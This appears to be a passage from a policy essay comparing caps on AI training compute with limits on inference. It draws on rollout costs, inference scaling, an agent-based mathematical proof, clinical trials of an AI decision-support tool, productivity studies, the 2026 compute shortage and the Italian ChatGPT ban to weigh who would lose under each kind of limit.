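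The model also assumes that the frontier is eventually finished, at most a year late, and that the danger ends then. A halt lasting decades would postpone better models for much longer, and the freed compute might never be needed for the last stage of research. Gan also assumes a single laboratory with no rival that reacts to the rule, and regulators who can tell safety research from capability research, which is often hard. The model measures services rather than money, so it can't show who would pay.

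### Who loses, and when

The two kinds of limit still differ in when the losses come, how certain they are and who bears them. When governments lift an inference limit, users can return to the existing models the same day. After a training cap ends, developers still have to train the models they missed. Bostrom warns that capabilities might then jump dangerously fast if chips and algorithms had kept improving during the cap. To avoid such a jump, governments would have to lift the cap gradually, so some of the losses would continue.

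Estimates of the benefits lost to a training cap also depend far more on guesses about the future than estimates for an inference limit do. The level of risk that Bostrom finds acceptable depends heavily on how long superintelligence would let people live, and Gan's answer can change with the share of compute that a laboratory spends on research, which outsiders know only roughly. An AI company can use its records to estimate how many requests an inference limit would have blocked last month. It would still have to guess what the answers were worth, but it could ask the customers who received them.

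Nobody can list the people who would lose most from a training cap, because they may not use AI at all. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want superintelligence early, since they have less to lose and the old and sick have less time to wait. A 30-year-old programmer who relies on today's models would probably prefer a training cap to an inference limit, but an 80-year-old woman with heart failure who has never used a chatbot might reasonably prefer the inference limit if it left researchers free to develop a model that could help find her a treatment.

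## When running a model is part of building the next one

To slow AI development, a government has to take away something developers need or make them use it less efficiently. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists these needs as training compute, compute for experiments, and human or automated labour. Automated labour is a form of inference, and so is much of what happens inside a training run. This is the main reason to consider limiting inference, even though users would lose some of its benefits. A second reason is that a finished model can often do more if it runs for longer, which a training cap doesn't prevent.

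Neither reason applies equally to all inference. Answering a doctor's question about a drug dose does very little to help build the next model, although the doctor's payment helps buy chips for research. Some other uses of inference contribute a lot to building that model.

### How inference goes into a new model

Reinforcement learning is the most direct case. The developer gives the model a batch of, say, 1,000 problems and has it write perhaps 16 answers to each. A program, another model or a person scores the answers. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the better ones more likely, and the adjusted model starts on the next batch. One common method compares each answer's score only with the scores of the other answers to the same problem. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, even though writing them used computing power.

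Writing these answers, which researchers call rollouts, is inference, and it runs on the same software that serves customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% or more than 90% of the time in a training step. In the paper's own tests, which included shorter answers, the figure was 49% to 58%. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a small model to suggest approaches to a large one. Nearly all of a typical 413-second step went to running models that weren't being trained, with about 300 seconds for the large model's answers and 85 for judging them. Updating the small model took 10 seconds.

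Generation's share is smaller when measured in FLOP. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every token, and 57% if the developer trains on only one answer in four. Generation takes a larger share of the time because the model generates one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. A regulator who counted chip-hours could therefore classify a run as mostly inference when one who counted FLOP would classify it as mostly training.

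Rollouts also weaken the cable check described earlier, in which inspectors infer from a data centre's slow connections that it can't train large models. Gholipour and colleagues describe systems in which some chips write answers while others update the model, using answers written by a slightly older version of it. The chips that write answers need new parameters from time to time, but they don't all need fast connections to one another. A data centre cleared for inference only could do much of the work of reinforcement learning, provided its operator could send the answers elsewhere.

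The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning may be valuable in themselves. Developers usually discard them after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model has learned, besides its parameters. If a developer can train another model from that record, as the title indicates, inspectors would have to track text as well as chips and weights.

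Models also write training data outside reinforcement learning. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer could have a reasoning model write many proofs and computer programs, check them, and add the best to the pre-training data for the next model. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with 100 billion active parameters, writes the 15 trillion tokens needed to train another of the same size. Writing them takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 9 × 10^24 needed to train on them. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the writing takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much as the training. A developer this selective would therefore use most of their compute on inference before the official training run begins.

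Repeating this process can greatly improve a system, at least in a game. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began with a network that suggested moves almost at random. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to choose each move, and so played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the results of the search, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program was good enough to win 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level even without search, so an ability that had at first required a lot of inference was now in the parameters. Ord thinks a similar process might rapidly improve language models, but in October 2025 he noted that no laboratory was known to have made it work for them. Many useful tasks have no measure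 of success as reliable as the result of a Go game.

Coding agents contribute differently, by writing software, running experiments and increasingly deciding what to try next. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%, with similar time budgets of five to seven days. When IFP reported in August 2026, it was less clear whether such work was already speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a faster trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. A training cap doesn't count the agents' compute, since writing code for an experiment doesn't adjust a model's parameters, but the code may let a developer train a better model within the cap.

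### Ord's two kinds of inference

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which answers a user's request, from inference during training, whose output is used to build a new model. The two have quite different consequences for training thresholds.

More inference at deployment can make up for less training. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. The first version of his analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a rule of thumb in which each factor of ten in inference is worth 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that runs with 10,000 times the usual inference, this gives

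24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this up to 10^27. A model well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 could then match one far above it, at least on tasks that reward long reasoning, such as mathematics and programming. The gains often level off, however, and on most questions nobody would pay for 10,000 times the compute. The danger would come first from somebody who did so for a few important tasks.

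DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a practical example of this problem. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts its training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. It's an imperfect example of inference scaling, since DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. But it shows that a developer could stay below the EU's threshold and still produce a model near the frontier of its time.

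In the first version, from February 2025, Ord concluded that inference at deployment threatened to make training thresholds unworkable. In the October revision, he says only that it complicates them. He argues that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, even though they also benefit from extra inference, so a training threshold can still pick out many of the models that matter most. He also points out that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute.

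Counting deployment towards the threshold, as in the rule that Caputo discusses, is an obvious but flawed fix. As Ord explains in his first version, thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, but this one would depend on how people use them. Ord considers a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have post-trained to reason at length, though he thinks it would blur a clear line. Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare the most reasoning a model may do per request and test for dangerous capabilities at that setting. Neither change rations anyone's use, although a bad test result might lead a developer to lower the setting.

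Inference during training poses less of a problem for thresholds, because a regulator can count it. According to Ord, the AI Act counts it as training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, rated speed and average utilisation. Each stage of reinforcement learning used 32 Nvidia B200 chips just to run the models that judged answers, and the developer included them in the total. If MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training counted such work, those 32 chips, at about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, could exhaust it in about 16 days at full speed. Large developers already use far more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, roughly as much as for pre-training.

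However, the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer places a model on the EU market. Ord warns that a company could secretly use inference to improve its best model considerably and keep the result in-house. A ban on large training runs would close this gap for rollouts and written data, if inspectors counted them. It would still miss the coding agents. They fit neither of Ord's categories because they don't answer customers' requests and needn't produce training data.

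### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI used large-scale inference to solve a famous mathematical problem. This is a hard case for anyone who wants to limit inference without losing its benefits. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which engineers use to design aircraft and forecasters use to predict the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time.

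OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, proved that a fluid's smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. The agents worked in groups, ran code and exchanged messages. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and also passed useful ideas between groups. The proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to turn it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

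The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. Over 88 hours, this is an average of 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 for each agent. OpenAI hasn't said how large the model is, but two plausible sizes give a rough idea of the computation:

| Active parameters | FLOP for the whole output | Average speed | Share of Aguirre's speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 0.08% |
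| 1 trillion | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.8% |

The agents used further computation, possibly several times as much, to read the problem and one another's messages. Even so, the run probably stayed far below Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, although he wants to restrict exactly this kind of run, in which thousands of copies work together on one problem. A yearly allowance would not single it out either, since hundreds of Google's cloud customers each use at least seven times as many tokens in a year as the agents wrote. A limit on the amount of inference that was strict enough to prevent the Navier–Stokes run would therefore also restrict many ordinary businesses.

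We can't tell from the proof how much of the achievement came from inference alone. OpenAI had been training the new model only since 28 August, described it as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and moved the agents to a further-trained version during the run. Either a training cap that prevented this model or a limit on inference might have delayed the proof. In either case, mathematicians would have waited longer for the discovery, but nobody would have lost a service they were already using.

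It is also unclear whether the run helped build the next model. OpenAI presents it as a test of the new model's abilities and doesn't say whether it trained on the results. But computer-checked proofs are the kind of text that Ord expects developers to train on. The same 130 billion tokens could contribute to mathematics and, a week later, be used to train a stronger model. A regulator who wanted to allow the mathematics but restrict the training would need to know what the developer did with the transcripts.

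### A limit that spares most users

Larsen and Dean divide inference by who uses it. External inference serves customers through a chatbot, a coding tool or an API. Internal inference is the company's own use, including rollouts, coding agents and tests of new models. Inference limits differ most from training caps when they apply to external inference on existing models, because they take away answers that people rely on. They differ least when they apply to internal inference that advances new models, because they mostly delay what users might get later.

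A government could therefore restrict the second kind and leave most users alone. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, 64% goes to research on capabilities and about a fifth to customers, so a restriction could cover a lot of compute without reducing the customers' share. Some proposals would go further and move the research compute to customers. Any restriction would have to exempt some internal work that benefits users, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that capability research is hard to define precisely, and they include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A run like the one on Navier–Stokes could be classified either way, though it would have been external if a university had rented the same agents for the same problem.

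One objection is that customers' use of a model can help train the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a company could pay an outside firm to generate rollouts or training data with its model and send the results back, or could train on its records of customers' conversations. It proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Users would lose something under these bans, because a developer could no longer use their conversations to correct a model's mistakes, but they would lose far less than under rationing.

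Enforcing them would be harder. Two mathematicians who had been working on related problems had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI says nobody looked at their data to solve Navier–Stokes. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models, but it can't rule it out. An outside auditor would need records that could settle this question. Larsen and Dean want companies to log whether each piece of inference feeds into training, and the AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors extensive access inside the companies.

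A ban on sending data back doesn't help when the customer is an AI developer. A start-up can pay for a frontier model to write its training code and plan its experiments, and to the company selling the service this is ordinary external inference. Stopping it would require checking what customers are doing. Ansari notes that checks on training deal with large, identifiable customers and long jobs, whereas inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. A programmer improving a hospital's scheduling software might send much the same requests as one improving a training program. If regulators decided that such checks were too intrusive, a training cap would still prevent the start-up from training a very large model, but not from using rented agents to find algorithms that make a small one perform better.

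## What scarce inference costs medicine, science and business

The harm from a limit on external inference depends on which uses it displaces. Medical advice takes little compute, so clinics could keep it even under a severe limit. Coding agents take an enormous amount, so any rule that removes much of the world's inference would have to restrict them. Whether doctors, scientists and firms lose what they use today therefore depends partly on how much compute each needs and partly on who gets what remains.

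### How much compute each field needs

The programs that detect tumours in scans are usually image classifiers, which are far smaller than large language models. ResNet-50, a classifier that researchers have used widely since 2015, needs about 8 billion FLOP to process a small picture. The language model with 100 billion active parameters from the earlier examples needs 25 times as much to produce one token. A high-resolution scan might take a hundred times as much computation as a small picture, which is about what the language model needs to produce four tokens.

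Written advice takes more inference, though not a lot. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician moves on from one of five parts of a patient's record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool with responses capped at 1,024 tokens. One response for each of the five parts would total at most about 5,000 tokens. The AI cost an average of $0.04 per patient.

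For office work, Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. The average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, so someone who asks 20 questions a day receives about 16,000 tokens. Coding agents use much more because they read long files and call the model repeatedly. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to roughly a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from an expensive model or 25 million from a cheap one.

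| Use | Output tokens | FLOP, with 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One small picture, with an image classifier | none | 8 × 10^9 |
| One visit to a Penda clinic | up to about 5,000 | 10^15 |
| An office worker's 20 questions | 16,000 | 3 × 10^15 |
| A Meta employee's average day | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 |
| An Apple engineer's most expensive day | 5 to 25 million | 1 to 5 × 10^18 |
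| The Navier–Stokes run | 130 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

These figures leave out the compute used for reading. This matters most for coding agents, which read about 25 tokens for every one they write, although servers can store and reuse much of what the agents have already read. The Apple engineer's $300 would pay for AI Consult's work on 7,500 patients, about a week of visits to all of Penda's clinics.

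Even a tool like this for the whole world would need surprisingly little. Imagine ten billion medical consultations a year, more than one for everybody alive, with 10,000 output tokens each, twice the Penda figure. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the models would have to write

10^10 × 10^4 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^6,

or about 3 million tokens a second.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million chips of two Blackwell types, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the request. For each new token, chips must fetch stored results for all the text so far from memory. Longer requests mean more stored data per user, so the same chips can serve fewer people at once. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output,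 Epoch AI's theoretical model gave 36 billion tokens a second, which Epoch AI lowered to 20 billion after comparing the model with 111 test runs on real hardware. With 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate drops to 500 million.

The world's consultations would take 0.02% of the higher figure and 0.6% of the lower one. If every doctor worked the same eight hours and used a model three times as large as Kimi K2.6, the share could reach 6% of the lower figure, but doctors live in different time zones and few patients have records that long. Epoch AI calculates that software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple do, or 60 to 1,250 times as much as all consultations. A government could therefore halve the world's inference and still leave plenty for every doctor, provided doctors received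 it.

### What the trials found

A use that takes little compute may also do little good, so the case for medicine depends partly on how well AI Consult works. In the study by Korom and colleagues, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, about half of Penda's clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians then reviewed the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. But when Penda phoned the patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI.

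Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with funding from the Gates Foundation. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or was harmed, for example by a missed diagnosis.

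The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but anything from 13 fewer to one more was plausible. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The clearest improvement was in the diagnoses and treatment plans, which experts comparing patient records judged appropriate more often in the AI group. Patients in that group also spent an average of $0.15 less on antibiotics, almost four times what the AI cost.

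One reason for the weak effect on health may be that many people who visit a clinic would get better anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The article adds that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths or hospital stays. Another reason is that clinicians often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians had followed fewer than 20% in full.

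Even a small benefit can be good value. If the tool does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, the inference needed to prevent each one costs about $8. The benefit could also be larger elsewhere. Penda already had regular audits and an older system of automatic reminders, which needs no language model and had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic without these has more room to improve, so it would lose more from a limit. But part of the benefit might last even if the tool were taken away. During the first study, the share of visits in which a clinician's initial notes set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, because the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes.

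In business, the best evidence comes from software. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment at two companies in which developers completed about 26% more tasks with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Newer tools have larger effects, but much of the gain disappears before the software is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Once they used agents that work on their own, they recorded 180% more changes to code than they would have without AI, but the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the gain shrank to 30% nearer the finished product. The developers chose their own tools, so this wasn't an experiment. If these estimates are roughly right, though, much of the extra activity never becomes software that anyone uses, and firms could probably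 lose a good part of their inference without losing nearly as much of the benefit.

Time savings are also a poor guide to output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved with AI and the change in their output, and 36% of users thought their output had fallen. Some of the saved time may go into leisure or better work. Losing that time would hurt mainly the workers, and it wouldn't show up in a firm's production figures. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which measured behaviour directly, found that Microsoft's Copilot for office work changed the number of e-mails people replied to by less than 2%.

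Such experiments are becoming harder to run. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI while believing that it made them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). A follow-up with newer tools failed to produce reliable results, partly because developers refused to work without AI. METR (2026) is now considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. The refusals suggest that these developers would strongly resent an inference limit, but they don't show how much less work the developers would finish, since the 2025 group misjudged how AI affected their speed.

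AI has produced impressive individual results in science, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, but there is much less trial evidence. The closest thing to a trial in the earlier sections is the AI safety project in which Anthropic's models far outperformed two human researchers. A comparison with two people on one problem can't show what AI does for an average laboratory. Scientists write a lot of software, so the results for programmers probably apply to that part of their work. In the rest of their work, AI's value may lie in rare discoveries, which a trial of ordinary size would usually miss.

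### The same cut can cost 15% or 38%

Because fields differ so much in need and in benefit, the size of a limit says little about its cost. A simple example has 100 units of demand for inference. Medicine wants 5 units worth 20 each, science 25 units worth 6 each, and business 70 units worth 2 each. The values are invented, though the small share for medicine fits the figures above. Together, the 100 units are worth

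5 × 20 + 25 × 6 + 70 × 2 = 390.

A limit then removes 30 of them.

| How the cut falls | Medicine loses | Science loses | Business loses | Value lost | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least valuable uses go first | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 15% |
| Every field loses 30% | 1.5 | 7.5 | 21 | 117 | 30% |
| Businesses outbid clinics | 5 | 0 | 25 | 150 | 38% |
| Businesses outbid clinics and laboratories | 5 | 25 | 0 | 250 | 64% |

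When businesses outbid the clinics, medicine accounts for only a sixth of the missing compute but two thirds of the missing value.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because it treats every unit within a field as equally valuable. A firm might use AI both to find a dangerous fault in a braking system and to decorate its slides. If every user can drop the least valuable uses first, and value rises with the square root of compute as in the earlier formula, cutting everyone's compute by 30% loses only 16% of the value. So officials who can't tell which uses matter most might do tolerably well by cutting everyone's allowance equally and letting people choose what to give up. This works badly for a small clinic that uses AI for only one thing and has nothing trivial to drop.

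A market gives scarce inference to whoever pays most, and a hospital in a poor country can pay less than a software company even if its use does more good. But medical advice needs so few tokens that the price of inference would have to rise a long way before businesses outbid clinics. At Penda, the price could rise to almost four times its level in the trial before the AI cost more than it saved on antibiotics. At ten times that level, the AI would cost $0.40 per patient, compared with the $3.71 that patients in the AI group spent on antibiotics.

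Delay may be a bigger problem for clinics than price. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it considered quick answers more important than the better reasoning of slower models. It had also tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. If a limit made requests wait ten minutes at busy times, AI Consult would lose much of its value, even if the yearly allowance was more than enough. The same wait would matter less to a mathematician, who could leave a batch of proofs to be checked overnight. Reserving inference for clinics would solve this problem, but someone would have to decide which organisations qualify.

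### The shortage of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had to ration inference, though no law required it. This is the closest real example of a binding limit, and it shows who gives something up when companies decide how to ration. In May, Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold. At those rates, capacity that just met demand at the start would meet 34% of it after one year and 12% after two. Epoch AI couldn't say whether the shortage had already begun, because its estimate of demand, 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, overlapped with its estimate of supply.

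Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reaching their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes in late March. Anthropic tightened its limits at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had also lowered a default reasoning setting in its coding tool. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, each week grew to four million.

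AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that companies limit usage because heavy users are expensive to serve. Someone who uses an ordinary internet service ten times as much as other people costs the company hardly anything extra, but with AI the cost is roughly ten times as high. Heim thinks companies have so far preferred usage limits to higher prices because limits leave everybody some access. They do charge more for more service, however. ChatGPT has subscriptions at $20 and $200 a month, and in May developers paid 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI expects a lasting shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models and leave the largest ones to coding and other work that justifies the price.

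This rationing looks more like the 15% row of the table than the 38% row. The companies restricted their heaviest users, gave some people faster but less thorough answers, and stopped generating videos. But they chose by revenue, which only sometimes matches how much good a use does. For example, a fourth coding agent for a software engineer may not do more good than a better model for a student who pays nothing.

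A shortage also differs from a legal limit because high demand encourages companies to increase supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. If the law capped total use, building more chips wouldn't produce more answers.

By the end of the year, parts of the market had gone from shortage to surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported the sudden change in late November. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by almost 30%. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some start-ups seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use. *Some AI Startups Rented Too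 Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of that report, attributes the surplus to long contracts under which start-ups keep paying for servers that sit idle between training runs.

This doesn't prove that people had stopped wanting more inference. A start-up may have spare servers for a month while another company turns customers away, and a chip that is idle between training runs may not be free when users need it. But rents probably wouldn't have fallen by almost 30% if every company were still desperate for chips. Since the rent is roughly what the least eager customer will pay, the fall also suggests that the least valuable uses were worth less than before. The same cut in inference would therefore have done more harm in the spring, when users had already given up their less important requests, than in December. Anyone who set a ceiling based on the tenfold growth Epoch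 AI estimated in May would have to revise their estimate of its harm within months.

### When access stops suddenly

Users have sometimes lost access to a model overnight, and the effect on their work seems to be a direct measure of what inference is worth. In the best-known case, which began on 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. Three studies of programmers on GitHub each reached a different conclusion about the block's effects.

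Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian developers who listed a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software, but they recovered within days. A developer had only a 2.4% chance of making a release on any given day, so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points. There was no measurable change in total activity.

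The same economists withdrew that conclusion a year later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 developers and found no systematic change in the total output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing faults. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. The economists suggest this was because ChatGPT made many programming mistakes at the time, and beginners took a long time to find them.

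Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 developers for four months instead of two weeks, comparing Italy with France and Portugal, and the loss reappeared. During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages, which the study treats as a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what the four-day comparison found. Software projects take weeks, so the longer study is probably the better guide to a lasting limit, though a longer period also gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the results.

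All three studies probably understate what developers would lose without any AI, because GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots still worked in Italy. Developers could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Italians' searches for such networks rose soon after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether these alternatives affected their results and think the effect was small. A limit that covered every company would remove most of these alternatives, though people could still run open-weight models on their own computers.

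Share prices moved much more than output did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value during the ban, relative to less exposed firms. Four weeks of lost work can't explain this, because a firm valued at 15 years of profit would lose only 0.6% of its value if it made no profit for a month. Investors may have feared that Italy would go on restricting AI, and the exposed firms didn't noticeably recover in the two months after the ban. The 9% may therefore be closer to the cost of a permanent limit than any of the GitHub figures. But it reflects what investors feared, and it only compares some firms with others. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change, possibly because the ban protected large companies from smaller and newer rivals,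 which lost the most.

Service outages are shorter still, yet *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that fewer shares changed hands while ChatGPT was down, especially shares in companies that had just released news. An investor who can't digest the news within the hour may have no reason to trade on it later. For uses like this, as for the Penda clinics, even a brief interruption eliminates the benefit instead of delaying it.

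People can postpone much of their office work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, through four working days without language models, during which they kept a diary. They found web searches tedious, accepted lower standards in their writing, and worked late or put tasks off until the study was over. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. The study therefore disrupted their work less than four typical days without AI would have, because they moved the hardest work to other days. People can't put work off until a limit ends if it lasts for years.

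In other ways, a short interruption exaggerates the loss. It removes the most valuable uses along with the trivial ones, whereas people limited to 70% of their inference can keep the most valuable. It also gives people no time to adapt. Some of the diarists asked colleagues for help and found it better than the model's, and several said they understood their work more clearly or felt prouder of it. One thought that people would talk to each other more if the experiment lasted a year.

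The Italian figures also date from 2023, when people used ChatGPT to answer questions. Agents now do whole tasks that a firm may no longer have the staff to do itself, so a sudden ban today would probably reduce such a firm's output by far more than 6.4% at first. After a year, the firm might have hired programmers to replace the agents, and its loss would then be mostly their wages.

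## Why inference limits would meet more political resistance

A firm that loses its coding agents to a new law knows what it has lost and whom to blame, but if a training cap prevents next year's agents from being built, it can only guess how useful they would have been. Psychology and the history of welfare cuts both suggest that taking away an existing benefit causes more political trouble than preventing a future one. A well-known theory of lobbying seems to predict the opposite, because a training cap hurts a few rich companies, which can organize more easily than the millions of strangers hurt by an inference limit.

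### Why a loss weighs more than a missed gain

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In 1992 they fitted a formula to the choices that 25 graduate students made between gambles. For the typical student, gaining x dollars was worth x^0.88, and losing x dollars was worth −2.25 × x^0.88. The missed gain that weighs as much as a $10 loss is then the solution of

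x^0.88 = 2.25 × 10^0.88,

which is about $25. If AI users felt the same way, somebody who lost $10 worth of service a month to an inference limit would mind about as much as somebody who missed $25 worth of improvement because of a training cap.

Brief ownership is enough to create this effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would accept for it. They offered other students a choice between a mug and money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the typical non-owner would take $3.12 instead of one. The owners had only just received their mugs, so reliance can't explain the difference. People might therefore resent losing a model the day after its release, before any clinic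 had reorganised its work around it.

These numbers may overstate the effect. When Plott and Zeiler (2005) repeated the mug experiment with more training and paid practice rounds, the gap disappeared. The reference point may also be what people recently expected to have, rather than what they have now, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). Someone who has received a better model every few months may count the next one as already theirs and feel a training cap as a loss. Investors almost certainly would, because an AI company's share price includes the profits that people expect from models nobody has built yet. A credible training cap would therefore make shareholders poorer on the day a government announced it.

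### Lessons from pension cuts

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit because they know voters resent losses. Limiting inference could expose them to more blame than capping training, since voters may lose access to a chatbot they already use and know which law is responsible. Voters can seldom name a cure they missed because training was capped.

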